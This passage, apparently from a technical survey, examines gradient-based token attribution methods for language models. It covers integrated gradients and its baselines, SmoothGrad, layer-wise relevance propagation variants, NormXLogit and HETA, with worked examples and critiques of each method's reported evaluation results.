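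They illustrate saturation with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In the earlier example, 1 − e^(−5x), the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, but integrated gradients gives 0.993, the whole rise in the output.

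This agreement is an instance of completeness, the property that the scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). On each short stretch of the path, the output changes by the sum of each input's gradient times its step, and adding up the stretches gives the total change. Bau describes the method as splitting an ordinary line integral into one part per pixel. Completeness can also be used to check the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues advise using more points if the sum of the scores differs from F(x) − F(x′) by more than about 5%.

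Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how the method distributes it among the tokens. If the output rises from 0 to 1 in a text of 100 tokens, one token could score 1 and the rest 0, or every token could score 0.01. Because scores can be negative, two tokens could also score 5 and −4, with the rest at 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from several such properties, or axioms. For example, an input that doesn't affect the output must score zero, and two interchangeable inputs with equal values must score the same. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that only this method fits the axioms, and prove four new versions of those claims. These results help justify the formula, but none of the axioms mentioned here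 limits how many tokens can receive a nonzero score. The rule about irrelevant inputs seldom excludes a token in a transformer, because nearly every token has some effect on the output.

Integrated gradients can still remove some of the floor that a norm creates. In the single-head example "a dull film", suppose that the embeddings of "a" and "film" have no component in the two directions to which the head responds, which is consistent with the weights and values given there. With zero vectors as the baseline, "dull" then receives the whole output of −2 and the other two words receive nothing, whereas the gradient norm gave them 44% of the total. Replacing "a" with a zero vector changes nothing, because the head treats the two alike, but deleting "a" lowers the output by 0.4, because the remaining words then share its attention. The sharper attribution therefore measures the effect of replacing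 words with zeros rather than deleting them.

### Redundant and joint cues get the same score

The earlier two-cue models show the method's advantages and drawbacks. Both cues are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the text.

| | Redundant cues: min(1, a + b) | Joint cues: ab | Separate contributions: (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each cue | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients for each cue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
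| Fall in output if one cue is deleted | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

With redundant cues, the gradient is 1 until both cues reach 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.5. With joint cues, the gradient for a equals b, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and also averages 0.5. Integrated gradients therefore gives redundant cues a score of 0.5 each, where the plain gradient gives them 0. Its scores for joint cues add up to the output of 1, whereas the plain gradient's add up to 2. But each cue now scores 0.5 in all three models, so an editor can't tell from the scores whether deleting one word will remove the whole output, half of it or none.

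Computing the integral more accurately won't single out one cue. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the output's rise of 1, and interchangeable cues must receive equal scores, so each of the two gets 0.5. With ten redundant cues, each would get 0.1. These scores are more informative than ten zeros, but still diffuse. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs.

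Interactions can also give a score of zero to a word that affects the output. In the negation example, f = g − 2gn, the gradient for "good" falls from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the full phrase "not good". The positive and negative gradients cancel along the path, so "good" scores 0 and "not" scores −1, although deleting "good" would raise the output from −1 to 0.

The function min(a, b) is also a problem. With a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of zero, a is the smaller input along the entire path, so it receives the whole score, as it does with the plain gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this with a method from game theory that gives each input half the score, and call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

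### Text has no black image

For an image classifier, a black picture can serve as the neutral input because it is a valid input that shows no object. An empty text can't do this for a language model, because the path from the neutral input to the real text needs a starting vector for every token. The neutral input therefore has as many positions as the text, so the comparison can't measure the effect of length.

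Sundararajan and colleagues used vectors of zeros as the neutral input. They acknowledged that an all-zero embedding isn't a valid input for a text model, but reported that it worked well because, they argued, training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. Their evidence on text was a set of intuitive examples, such as "how many" in questions that ask for a number. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in the scores from a zero baseline in a question-answering example, and suggested that the baseline might be the reason.

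Later work on BERT and similar models often used the padding token as the baseline. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) objects that the padding token's vector is untrained and could lie close to some words and far from others. A word close to the baseline tends to get a low score because the path between them is short. Enguehard prefers the mask token, which BERT learned to treat as a gap that any word might fill.

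Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) compared mask and padding tokens on this criterion in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*. The output was 0.05 with 25 mask tokens and 0.80 with 25 padding tokens. With only one token, it was 1.36 for mask and 1.40 for padding, so even the mask token isn't neutral in a very short text.

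The baseline can also be the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers this option for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, alongside zeros, padding and masks. Each of these baselines keeps the markers for the start and end of a text unchanged, so their distance from the baseline is zero and so is their score. This makes the attribution cleaner, but it also hides any real effect of the markers. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, also lists random unrelated text as an option and warns that the choice of baseline can change the scores dramatically.

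The choice of baseline alone can make an attribution look concentrated. Suppose a model's logit is the sum of g·e over all tokens, where g is a fixed vector and e is a token's embedding, and three tokens contribute 3, 1 and 1. A zero baseline gives these same scores, so the top token accounts for 60% of the total. If the baseline vector itself contributes 1 at each position, the scores become 2, 0 and 0, and the top token accounts for the whole total. If it contributes −4, the scores become 7, 5 and 5, and the top token's share drops to 41%. The model, the text and the ranking of the tokens are the same in all three cases, and all three attributions satisfy completeness.

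Most models that generate text have no mask token. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest using zeros or padding as the baseline for them, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such models never learned to treat either as missing information. It applies integrated gradients to a model trained with a mask token, which provides a meaningful baseline. That option isn't available for explaining an existing model that has no mask token.

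### Keeping the path close to real words

Even with a good baseline, most points on the straight path correspond to no word. Halfway between the mask token and "tedious" lies a vector that the model never received in training, and its gradient there may have little to do with how it reads text. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured the average distance from the points on the path to the nearest real word and tried to reduce it. Their method, discretized integrated gradients, finds a path for each word as follows:

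1. List the nearest neighbours of every word in the vocabulary.
2. Start at the word in the text and choose one of its neighbours as an anchor. One rule takes the neighbour that step 3 would move least, and another takes the neighbour with the most numbers already between those of the word and those of the baseline.
3. Keep the anchor's numbers that lie in this range. Replace the others with the current word's numbers, moved a small step towards the baseline.
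4. Use the result as a point on the path, and repeat the search from the anchor.
5. Multiply the gradient at each point by the step to the next one, and add up the products.

For example, suppose the word is at (4, 2), the baseline at (0, 0) and the anchor at (3, 5), with four steps planned. The anchor's first coordinate, 3, lies between 0 and 4, so it stays. Its second coordinate, 5, doesn't lie between 0 and 2, so 2 − 2/4 = 1.5 replaces it. The resulting point is (3, 1.5).

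Sanyal and Ren tested the method on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with three sets of film reviews: SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. They measured comprehensiveness, among other things, which is the average fall in the probability of the predicted class when the top-ranked fifth of the words is removed. For DistilBERT on SST2, it was 0.248 with ordinary integrated gradients and 0.310 with their method. They report that their method beat the existing ones in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. People shown highlighted sentences also preferred its explanations, but their preference measures how reasonable an attribution looks, not how faithful it is.

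Sanyal and Ren got most of their improvement over integrated gradients even when they drew anchors at random from the whole vocabulary instead of searching for them carefully. They masked the top-ranked fifth of the words and measured the change in the log probability of the predicted class. On IMDB with DistilBERT, the change was −0.446 for integrated gradients, −0.834 with random anchors and −0.878 for their best version, so random anchors gave about 90% of the gain. On Rotten Tomatoes, they gave about 65%.

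The advantage also depended on the padding baseline. Enguehard repeated the comparison with both baselines. The table gives comprehensiveness scores on SST2 (higher is better).

| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | RoBERTa, padding | RoBERTa, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.085 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
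| Discretized integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.292 | 0.287 |

The discretized method was better in all nine combinations of model and dataset when padding was the baseline, but ordinary integrated gradients was better in all nine when the mask token was. Changing the baseline thus helped more than changing the path, which weakens the case that points far from real words are the main problem.

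Comprehensiveness is a safer guide here than the log-probability measure. Gradient times input uses no baseline, so changing the baseline shouldn't affect its results. But when Enguehard switched the baseline to the mask token, the method's log-probability result for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes moved from −0.806 to −0.438, while its comprehensiveness stayed at 0.143. The switch probably changed the test itself, so that the mask token also replaced the words the test blanked out.

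Sinha Roy and Kundu saw a different fault in the discretized method. Its path can go far from both endpoints, with points bunched in some places and sparse in others. Their version, uniform discretized integrated gradients, first marks equally spaced points on the straight line between the endpoints, then looks for a real word near each one. It also uses the mask token as its baseline.

On SST2 with DistilBERT, Sinha Roy and Kundu report a comprehensiveness of 0.389, against 0.248 for ordinary integrated gradients. But 0.248 is identical to Sanyal and Ren's result with the padding token, so the comparison seems to change both the path and the baseline. Enguehard reports 0.445 for ordinary integrated gradients with the mask token, which is higher than both figures. The same is true for all six combinations of model and dataset that the two papers share, although differences in samples or code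 could account for some of the gap. On a question-answering task with BERT, where Sinha Roy and Kundu masked half of the tokens, their method improved comprehensiveness only from 0.732 to 0.742 for the start of the answer.

The new paths also make the integral harder to calculate. On BERT with IMDB, Sinha Roy and Kundu measured a median completeness error of 110% for the discretized method and 15% for their own. On DistilBERT with SST2, the errors were 33% and 25%, both far above the recommended limit of 5%. Sanyal and Ren had reported an average error of 3.7% for the discretized method on that same model and dataset, and neither paper explains the difference.

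### Moving one word at a time

Ordinary integrated gradients moves every word from its baseline to its real value at once. Halfway along the path, every word is a blend of the two, and the model may treat the text as a sentence with a different meaning. Enguehard's sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time. For each word, the baseline is the original text with only that word masked, and the path runs from there to the original text. The method then divides all the scores by a common factor.

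Completeness now holds for each word separately, so before that division a word's score equals the output for the full text minus the output with the word masked. One extra run of the model gives this difference exactly, while the gradients along the path take more computation and only approximate it. The ranking is therefore the same as from masking each word in turn. Enguehard calculated gradients at 50 points per word, and scoring 2,000 IMDB reviews for BERT took around five days on one graphics processor.

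With the mask token as the baseline, sequential integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness on SST2 of 0.473 for DistilBERT, 0.440 for RoBERTa and 0.392 for BERT. It beat ordinary integrated gradients in seven of the nine combinations, and changing the baseline to padding made little difference on SST2. This is good evidence for masking words, though the test somewhat favours the method, because the method ranks words by the effect of masking them and comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing them.

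If masking a cue sets it to zero, each redundant cue scores 0 under the sequential method and each joint cue scores 1. These scores show whether removing one word is enough to change the output, but again they don't identify redundant cues. The two methods are more useful together, because a pair of words that scores high under ordinary integrated gradients but near zero under the sequential method could be redundant. Removing both words would test this.

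None of these three reformulations came with a test of whether the score is concentrated in a few words. Removing the top fifth of a 25-word sentence removes five words, and a large effect shows that the five matter as a group, but not that the top word is the cause or that the five hold most of the total score.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, addresses noise in the gradient rather than saturation. On text, the noise goes into the embeddings:

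SmoothGrad = (1/N) Σₖ ∇F(x + εₖ),

where εₖ is the noise added to copy k. If the useless part of the gradient varies independently from copy to copy, averaging 25 copies reduces its size by a factor of five.

Averaging can make an important token stand out. In the earlier example with 4,096 numbers per embedding, an unimportant token had a norm of 0.64 and a token with a real effect had 0.81. After averaging 25 copies, the norms would be 0.13 and 0.52, so the important token would score four times as high as the other instead of a quarter higher. But in a prompt of 500 tokens, it would still account for only 0.8% of the total. The averaging must also come before the norm is taken. An average of 25 norms would leave the unimportant token near 0.64, because norms are never negative and can't cancel.

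Real gradients may not behave so conveniently, and the noisy copies, like the points on a straight path, don't correspond to real words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, compared SmoothGrad with plain gradients, scoring each word by the sum of its squared derivatives. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, SmoothGrad raised the correlation between these scores and people's ratings of each word's sentiment strength from 0.441 to 0.484. For two BERT models that classify relations, such as where a person lived, they measured the probability that a name in the relation outranked another word. SmoothGrad raised this probability from 0.949 to 0.960 on one dataset and lowered it from 0.670 to 0.664 on the other.

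These are modest changes, and both tests compare the scores with human judgments about which words should matter. They also square the integrated gradients values before summing them, so positive and negative parts no longer cancel within a token and the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. SmoothGrad scored higher than this version on all four datasets used to compare scores with human labels, but the result doesn't apply to standard integrated gradients.

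### Borrowing gradients from similar texts

The 2022 paper's own method, locally aggregated feature attribution, averages over other texts instead of noisy copies. Its example is a description of a computer for which the plain gradient misses the memory size, although that feature scores highly in descriptions of similar computers. The method takes three steps:

1. Use an internal layer of the model to find texts in the dataset that it represents in a similar way.
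2. Calculate a gradient score for every token in the text and in these neighbours.
3. Add to each token's own score a bonus based on the scores of the same or similar words in the neighbours.

The bonus for a word w is

λ × average over the neighbours of [Σₖ mₖ s(w, wₖ) / T],

where mₖ is the score of the neighbour's word wₖ, s measures how similar the two words are, T is the neighbour's length and λ sets the weight of the bonus.

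On the relation-classification tasks, the method scored 0.958 and 0.724, while the best existing methods scored 0.960 and 0.713. On SST-2, its correlation with human ratings was 0.494, compared with 0.441 for the plain gradient. Most of that improvement came from SmoothGrad, which Zhang and colleagues used as the starting point there and which reached 0.484 alone. They also chose the layer and other settings using the first 100 sentences of the test set, so the remaining gain of 0.010 may be slightly overstated.

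A third test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT to predict prices from about a million descriptions of computer products, then masked the highest-scoring tokens in 200 of the descriptions. When they masked between 5% and 50% of the tokens, the tokens chosen by their method changed the predicted price more than those chosen by any other method.

However, the bonus raises the score of a word like "good" if it matters in similar reviews, even when it has no effect on this review's classification. Zhang and colleagues argue that the method remains faithful because the neighbours come from the model's own training data, but the model can still respond differently to the same word in different reviews.

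The bonus could also make the attribution more diffuse. Suppose there are ten neighbours of equal length and only exact matches count. If "the" occurs three times in each neighbour and scores 0.2 each time, while "dull" occurs once in two of them and scores 1 each time, the sums average 0.6 for "the" and 0.2 for "dull", so the common word gets three times the bonus. Zhang and colleagues warn that uninformative neighbours can mislead, but they didn't measure how the method changes the spread of the scores.

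### Tests on models that generate text

The path-based reformulations come from work on BERT and related models, with sentences or reviews as input. For generative models, *GrAInS* compares integrated gradients and SmoothGrad most directly. It scores the tokens of 50 prompts by how much they favour a good answer over a bad one, replaces the top three tokens for each answer, and builds its steering vectors from the resulting shifts inside the model. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's percentage accuracy on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given context.

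| Tokens chosen by | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2 | 48.1 | 68.0 | 50.1 |
| Random choice | 38.5 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 52.8 |
| Plain gradients | 41.7 | 55.3 | 69.1 | 55.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.1 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.4 | 60.9 | 70.9 | 59.8 |

Random tokens provide more than a quarter of the average gain, so accuracy after steering is only an indirect measure of whether a method found the right words. The lead of integrated gradients over plain gradients may not come entirely from the path, because as *GrAInS* defines the methods, only integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the token's distance from the baseline. Integrated gradients also needed only five points on the path.

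*GrAInS* tested the choice of tokens more directly by removing them. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, removing the tokens with the most negative scores made the good answer more probable relative to the bad one, and removing those with the most positive scores had the opposite effect, consistent with their signs. Steering worked best with the top three tokens for Llama and the top five for Qwen, and became less accurate with more, even though completeness allows the rest of the prompt to hold most of the score. But the highest-ranked tokens aren't as useful for every model and test. Huang and Chan found that integrated gradients did worse than random scores on comprehensiveness for Llama-3.1-70B.

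## Does changing how credit is passed back through the network help?

Integrated gradients changes the points at which a program calculates the gradient, but it keeps the ordinary backward pass. Other methods change the backward pass. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It divides the output score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's part among the units of the layer below, and so on down to the tokens. Its rules keep the sum of these parts constant throughout the network, as Ferrando and colleagues explain.

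### Sharing out a fixed total

If a unit computes the sum yⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ, the simplest rule gives each input a part in proportion to what it added:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / yⱼ) Rⱼ,

where R is the relevance, or credit, that a unit holds. If two inputs add 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays at 8 because the fractions add up to 1.

In a network that consists only of such sums, this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. The two differ at non-linear steps such as layer normalization, where the gradient-times-input scores don't add up to the output. Layer normalization divides a vector by a measure of its own size. A simplified version divides (3, 4) by its length, 5, which gives (0.6, 0.8). If the output is the first number, 0.6, its gradient with respect to the original vector is (0.128, −0.096), so gradient times input gives 0.384 and −0.384,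 which add up to zero instead of 0.6. The sum must be zero because normalization undoes any scaling of the vector, as it does in BERT.

The remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant. With the length fixed at 5, the gradient is (0.2, 0), and the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output. Ferrando and colleagues note that layer normalization then becomes a linear map plus a constant. Ali and colleagues (2022) adapted LRP to transformers in this way and also held the attention weights constant.

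### One attention step with two tokens

Suppose an attention head with a fixed query attends to two tokens, A and B. Each embedding has two numbers. The first is the token's match with the query, which determines its attention weight, and the second is the value it adds to the weighted average. Token A is (2.1, 4) and token B is (1, 0). The softmax gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.

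The formula derived earlier for a single head gives a plain gradient of (0.75, 0.75) for A and (−0.75, 0.25) for B. Treating the attention weights as constants removes the effect of the match, so the gradients become (0, 0.75) for A and (0, 0.25) for B.

| | Token A | Token B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.06 | 0.79 | 1.85 |
| Gradient norm, constant weights | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 4.58 | −0.75 | 3.83 |
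| Gradient times input, constant weights | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Half the credit through values, half through weights | 2.29 | −0.38 | 1.91 |
| Fall in output if the token is deleted | 3 | −1 | – |

With constant weights, the gradient-times-input scores add up to the output of 3, and A gets all of it. But the gradient norm still gives B a quarter of the total, so constant weights alone don't remove the floor that a norm creates.

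But B does affect the output. It takes a quarter of the attention away from A, and deleting it raises the output from 3 to 4. Treating the attention weights as constants misses this effect, along with the effect of words that direct attention. In a question about the code of the river, "river" helps the model select the right statement, but it gets no credit for doing so if the weights are held constant.

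AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) lets credit pass through the softmax by replacing it with a linear approximation. In the row with half the credit through the weights, B now has a negative score, which correctly indicates that deleting it would raise the output, but the scores add up to only 1.91. The missing credit goes to the approximation's constant term, which belongs to no token.

### Dividing credit between content and control

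Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, use the same approximation in a method for current generative models. They start from the vector that the last linear map uses to calculate the chosen token's logit. A single backward pass carries this vector to the input, and each input token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the resulting vector. The method is therefore gradient times input with a modified gradient.

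The main modification changes how credit passes through multiplication. In the earlier example of two joint cues, f = ab, gradient times input gave each cue a score of 1, for a total of 2, although the output was only 1. The same double counting occurs inside a transformer, where an attention weight multiplies a value and a gate multiplies the content of a neuron. Jantsch and colleagues pass half of the credit through the content and half through the control, meaning the gates and attention weights. In an attention head, they split the control half equally between queries and keys.

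They also varied the split of credit between the content and the control path on a set of factual sentences. The token rankings were best when 50–70% of the credit passed through the content. Holding all gates and attention weights constant would send 100% through the content, so on this dataset the rankings improved when the control path got some credit.

To test the rankings, they replaced the embeddings of either the highest-ranked tokens or all other tokens with zeros, then recorded the probability of the correct next token. A good ranking should give a low probability in the first case and a high one in the second. The table shows the difference between the two for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over different numbers of tokens. A higher value is better.

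| Method | Factual sentences | Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Plain gradients | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

This is good evidence of a more faithful ranking. The test suits the method, because multiplying a gradient by an embedding estimates the effect of replacing that embedding with zeros. But ordinary gradient times input has the same advantage and scores only 1.69 on film reviews, so the modified backward pass must account for much of the improvement. On SQuAD, averaging the attention weights does almost as well. The main comparison leaves out AttnLRP and other forms of LRP, so it can't show whether the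 new way of dividing credit improves on theirs.

On film reviews, removing the highest-ranked tokens still left the right answer with an average probability of 69%, compared with 84% when random tokens were removed. This test doesn't measure how narrow the attributions are. The evidence in a review is probably spread over many words, and a faithful attribution would have to be spread over them too.

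The improvement doesn't depend on conserving the total either. Jantsch and colleagues measured the gap between the summed scores and the logit as a fraction of the logit, where 0 would mean perfect conservation. The gap was 0.73 for their method and 1.01 for gradient times input. They estimate that each layer loses about 2.3% of the credit in the softmax. If that loss were constant, less than half the credit would remain after 32 layers. Conservation, like completeness, also doesn't limit how many tokens share the total.

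### Reading the scores from a later layer

Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, trace part of the problem to the difference between image and text models. In a convolutional image network, each unit responds to a local patch, so a high score in a deep layer still points to a region of the image. In a transformer, each position can draw on the whole text at every layer, so a high score at the position of "film" may come from information about "dull". They argue this from the structure of the two kinds of network and don't compare the spread of scores in trained ones. They conclude that scores calculated at the embeddings include a lot of information about word order and grammar that matters little for the classification.

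Their method calculates scores at a later layer and then works out which words they belong to:

1. At each position j, multiply the internal vector by its gradient, number by number, and add up the products to get a score aⱼ.
2. Feed the internal vector to the part of the pretrained model that predicts masked words. This gives a probability Dᵢⱼ that the vector represents word i of the text.
3. Give word i the score max(0, Σⱼ Dᵢⱼaⱼ).

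Suppose the position of "film" has a score of 2, and the model decodes its vector as "dull" with probability 0.6 and "film" with probability 0.3. That position then adds 1.2 to the score of "dull" and 0.6 to the score of "film".

Hou and Castanon tested this on RoBERTa-base by revealing the highest-ranked words of a masked text one after another, and by hiding the highest-ranked words of a complete text. The table gives the average accuracy during each test. A good ranking should give high accuracy when words are revealed and low accuracy when they are hidden.

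| Method | Film reviews, revealing | Film reviews, hiding | News topics, revealing | News topics, hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |
| Same score at the embeddings | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Decoded from a later layer | 0.867 | 0.609 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.804 | 0.756 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Shapley values | – | – | 0.905 | 0.567 |

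Using a later layer clearly improved on using the embeddings. On news topics, Shapley values and integrated gradients were still better in both tests, but they need many runs of the model, while this method needs one backward pass. The integrated gradients for film reviews come from a larger RoBERTa model, so that comparison is less reliable. The table shows the layer that did best on each dataset, layer 7 for reviews and layer 6 for news. Someone with a new task would have to find a good layer first.

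The method can make an attribution narrower by design, because it sets negative scores to zero and lets each position pass credit only to the few words with the highest probabilities. Hou and Castanon also found that far fewer words ranked among the most important for more than one class, such as both positive and negative reviews. This suggests words common to all texts have lost some of their score, but the count covers the whole dataset and doesn't show how many words hold most of the score in one text.

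The decoding step relies on a model that learned to identify the word at each position. A generative model learns to predict the next word instead, so its output layer would often produce a word that isn't in the text yet. The method would need a different decoder for generative models.

### Scoring words without a backward pass

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, do without gradients altogether. A classifier normally applies its last layer to a single position, which stands for the whole text. They apply it to the final vector at every position and take the logit for the class that the model predicted. A token's score is

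‖eᵢ‖ × logit at position i,

where ‖eᵢ‖ is the length of the token's embedding. They include the length because earlier work had found that rare, informative words tend to have longer embeddings. This factor depends only on the word, so "not" has the same one in every text.

The table shows how much the model's confidence falls on average when the highest-ranked tokens are removed. DecompX, which follows each token's contribution forward through the layers, works only on models like BERT.

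| Method | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, inference | LLaMA 2, questions | BERT, film reviews | BERT, inference | BERT, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.256 | 0.421 | 0.284 | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.273 |
| Gradient norm | 0.216 | 0.364 | 0.334 | 0.331 | 0.460 | 0.360 |
| Gradient times input | 0.236 | 0.442 | 0.353 | 0.339 | 0.456 | 0.364 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.220 | 0.448 | 0.336 | 0.367 | 0.466 | 0.364 |
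| Logit alone | 0.341 | 0.518 | 0.378 | 0.364 | 0.566 | 0.394 |
| NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.519 | 0.363 | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.402 |
| DecompX | – | – | – | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.460 |

On LLaMA 2, NormXLogit does better than the gradient methods on all three tasks, and on film reviews every gradient method does worse than a random order. The embedding length adds almost nothing there, since the logit alone does as well or better. On BERT, DecompX is clearly the best.

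But the comparison puts the gradient methods at a disadvantage. Abbasi and colleagues combine each token's values with the L1 norm, which removes their signs, even for gradient times input and integrated gradients. The ranking mixes supporting and opposing words, as in Zafar and colleagues' deletion test, whereas NormXLogit keeps the signs. Signed versions of the gradient methods might have done better, although their signs can be unreliable on BERT.

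When Abbasi and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked tokens instead of removing them, NormXLogit did worse than the gradient methods. They explain that the tokens it ranks highest matter in context but can't support the prediction alone. The evidence for greater faithfulness is therefore mixed, and none of these tests shows a narrower attribution.

In generative models such as LLaMA 2, the final vector at a position reflects only the words up to that point, so a correction later in the sentence can't affect the logit at "good". That logit also describes what the model would predict from that position, and the word may have little influence on the position where the model gives its answer. The method's main practical advantage is speed. For a text of 512 tokens, it takes 0.36 seconds, compared with 0.78 for the gradient norm and 1.79 for integrated gradients.

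### Adding curvature and masking

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, go in the opposite direction and combine three expensive measurements. Like integrated gradients, the method is meant to detect effects that a gradient of zero would miss. For f = x² at x = 0, the gradient is zero, but the second derivative, which measures how fast the gradient changes, is 2. The score of a token is

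M × (½S + ½I),

and its parts are as follows:

- M is the token's share of the attention that flows through all the layers to the position of the prediction, weighted by the size of its value vectors.
- S measures curvature, using the second derivatives of the output with respect to the token's embedding.
- I is the information lost when the token is masked. It compares the probabilities P and P′ of every possible next token v with and without the mask, as Σᵥ P(v) ln(P(v)/P′(v)).

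The Hessian, the full table of second derivatives, would have about 4.4 trillion entries for 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers each. Pramanik and colleagues avoid building it by computing its products with random vectors, which takes only a few extra passes through the model per token.

The curvature term, S, uses only the second derivatives within a token's own embedding and leaves out those that link two tokens. For the joint cues f = ab, the second derivatives with respect to a alone and b alone are both zero, so S misses their interaction. Masking detects it, because removing either cue removes the output. With redundant cues, the output is flat and masking one of them changes nothing, so both cues score zero. All three parts of HETA are non-negative, so it can't distinguish a word that supports the output from one that opposes it.

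The strongest evidence for HETA comes from changing the model's internal vectors. Pramanik and colleagues replaced the contributions of the highest-ranked tokens with those from a reference run and measured how far the log probability of the right answer fell. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a token's rank and its effect was 0.78 for HETA and 0.41 for plain gradients. Only 12% of HETA's top ten tokens had a negligible effect, compared with 35% for gradients. HETA has an advantage in this test because one of its terms already measures the effect of masking a token.

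Another test, averaged over four models, measured how often at least one of the top five tokens came from the known evidence after a similar intervention. The rate was 86% for HETA and 52% for integrated gradients. HETA's rate fell to 77% without curvature (the second-order effects that give the method its name), 73% without the masking term and 70% without the attention term, so all three help, but curvature helps least.

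On a standard deletion test, HETA scored 0.60, only slightly ahead of the next-best method at 0.59, while integrated gradients scored 0.52. On the soft version of comprehensiveness, HETA scored 10.3 on one dataset, and no competitor exceeded 2.05. Huang and Chan showed that soft measures like this can depend heavily on the average size of a method's scores, so the large gap may be weak evidence that HETA ranks words better.

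One experiment could have shown whether HETA's attributions are narrower. Pramanik and colleagues joined an irrelevant piece of a story to a scientific passage containing the answer to a question. They subtracted the share of the score on the story from the share on the words that gave the answer. The result must lie between −1 and 1, because all the shares add up to 1. But they report values from 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA and up to 3.78 for the next-best method. These values must be on a different scale, so we can't use them to determine what share of the score fell on the right words.

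The reported running times are also puzzling. Two tables list the same time, 455 seconds, for scoring 1,000 texts with GPT-J, but one is for texts of 512 tokens and the other for texts of 1,024. Masking each token of a 512-token text in turn requires 512 runs of the model, or 512,000 runs for 1,000 texts. At the theoretical peak speed of the A100 graphics processor that Pramanik and colleagues used, those runs alone would take about 10,000 seconds, or roughly half that if the program reused its computation for the unchanged start of each text. The method as described therefore probably takes much longer than the published time. Pramanik and colleagues report that approximating the Hessian and splitting the text into windows cuts the time to 245 seconds with a small loss of quality.

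### Scoring parts of the network instead of words

The methods so far all distribute the score over words. Stopping the backward pass earlier gives scores for parts of the network instead, where the effects may be less spread out. Jantsch and colleagues scored the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. They compared their scores with activation patching, which replaces one head's activity with its activity on another input and measures the change in the output.

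About 900 of the 1,024 heads had a negligible effect. The two methods agreed on 14 of the 20 most important heads, and their scores had a correlation of 0.80. The rankings of all heads agreed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.39, because the order of the 900 negligible heads is mostly noise. So for this task the causes inside the network are concentrated, and a backward pass finds most of them. On SQuAD, the backward pass took 129 seconds, while activation patching, which tests each part separately, took 5,371.

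A head or a neuron can take part in many unrelated computations, however, so knowing which ones matter doesn't explain what they contribute. Sparse features are an attempt to solve this problem. Researchers train an additional network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each internal vector x of the language model as

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + error.

The directions d₁ to dₙ are the same for every text, and they usually far outnumber the entries in x. The amounts a₁ to aₙ vary from text to text, and training pushes most of them to exactly zero. Ideally, each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a negative opinion.

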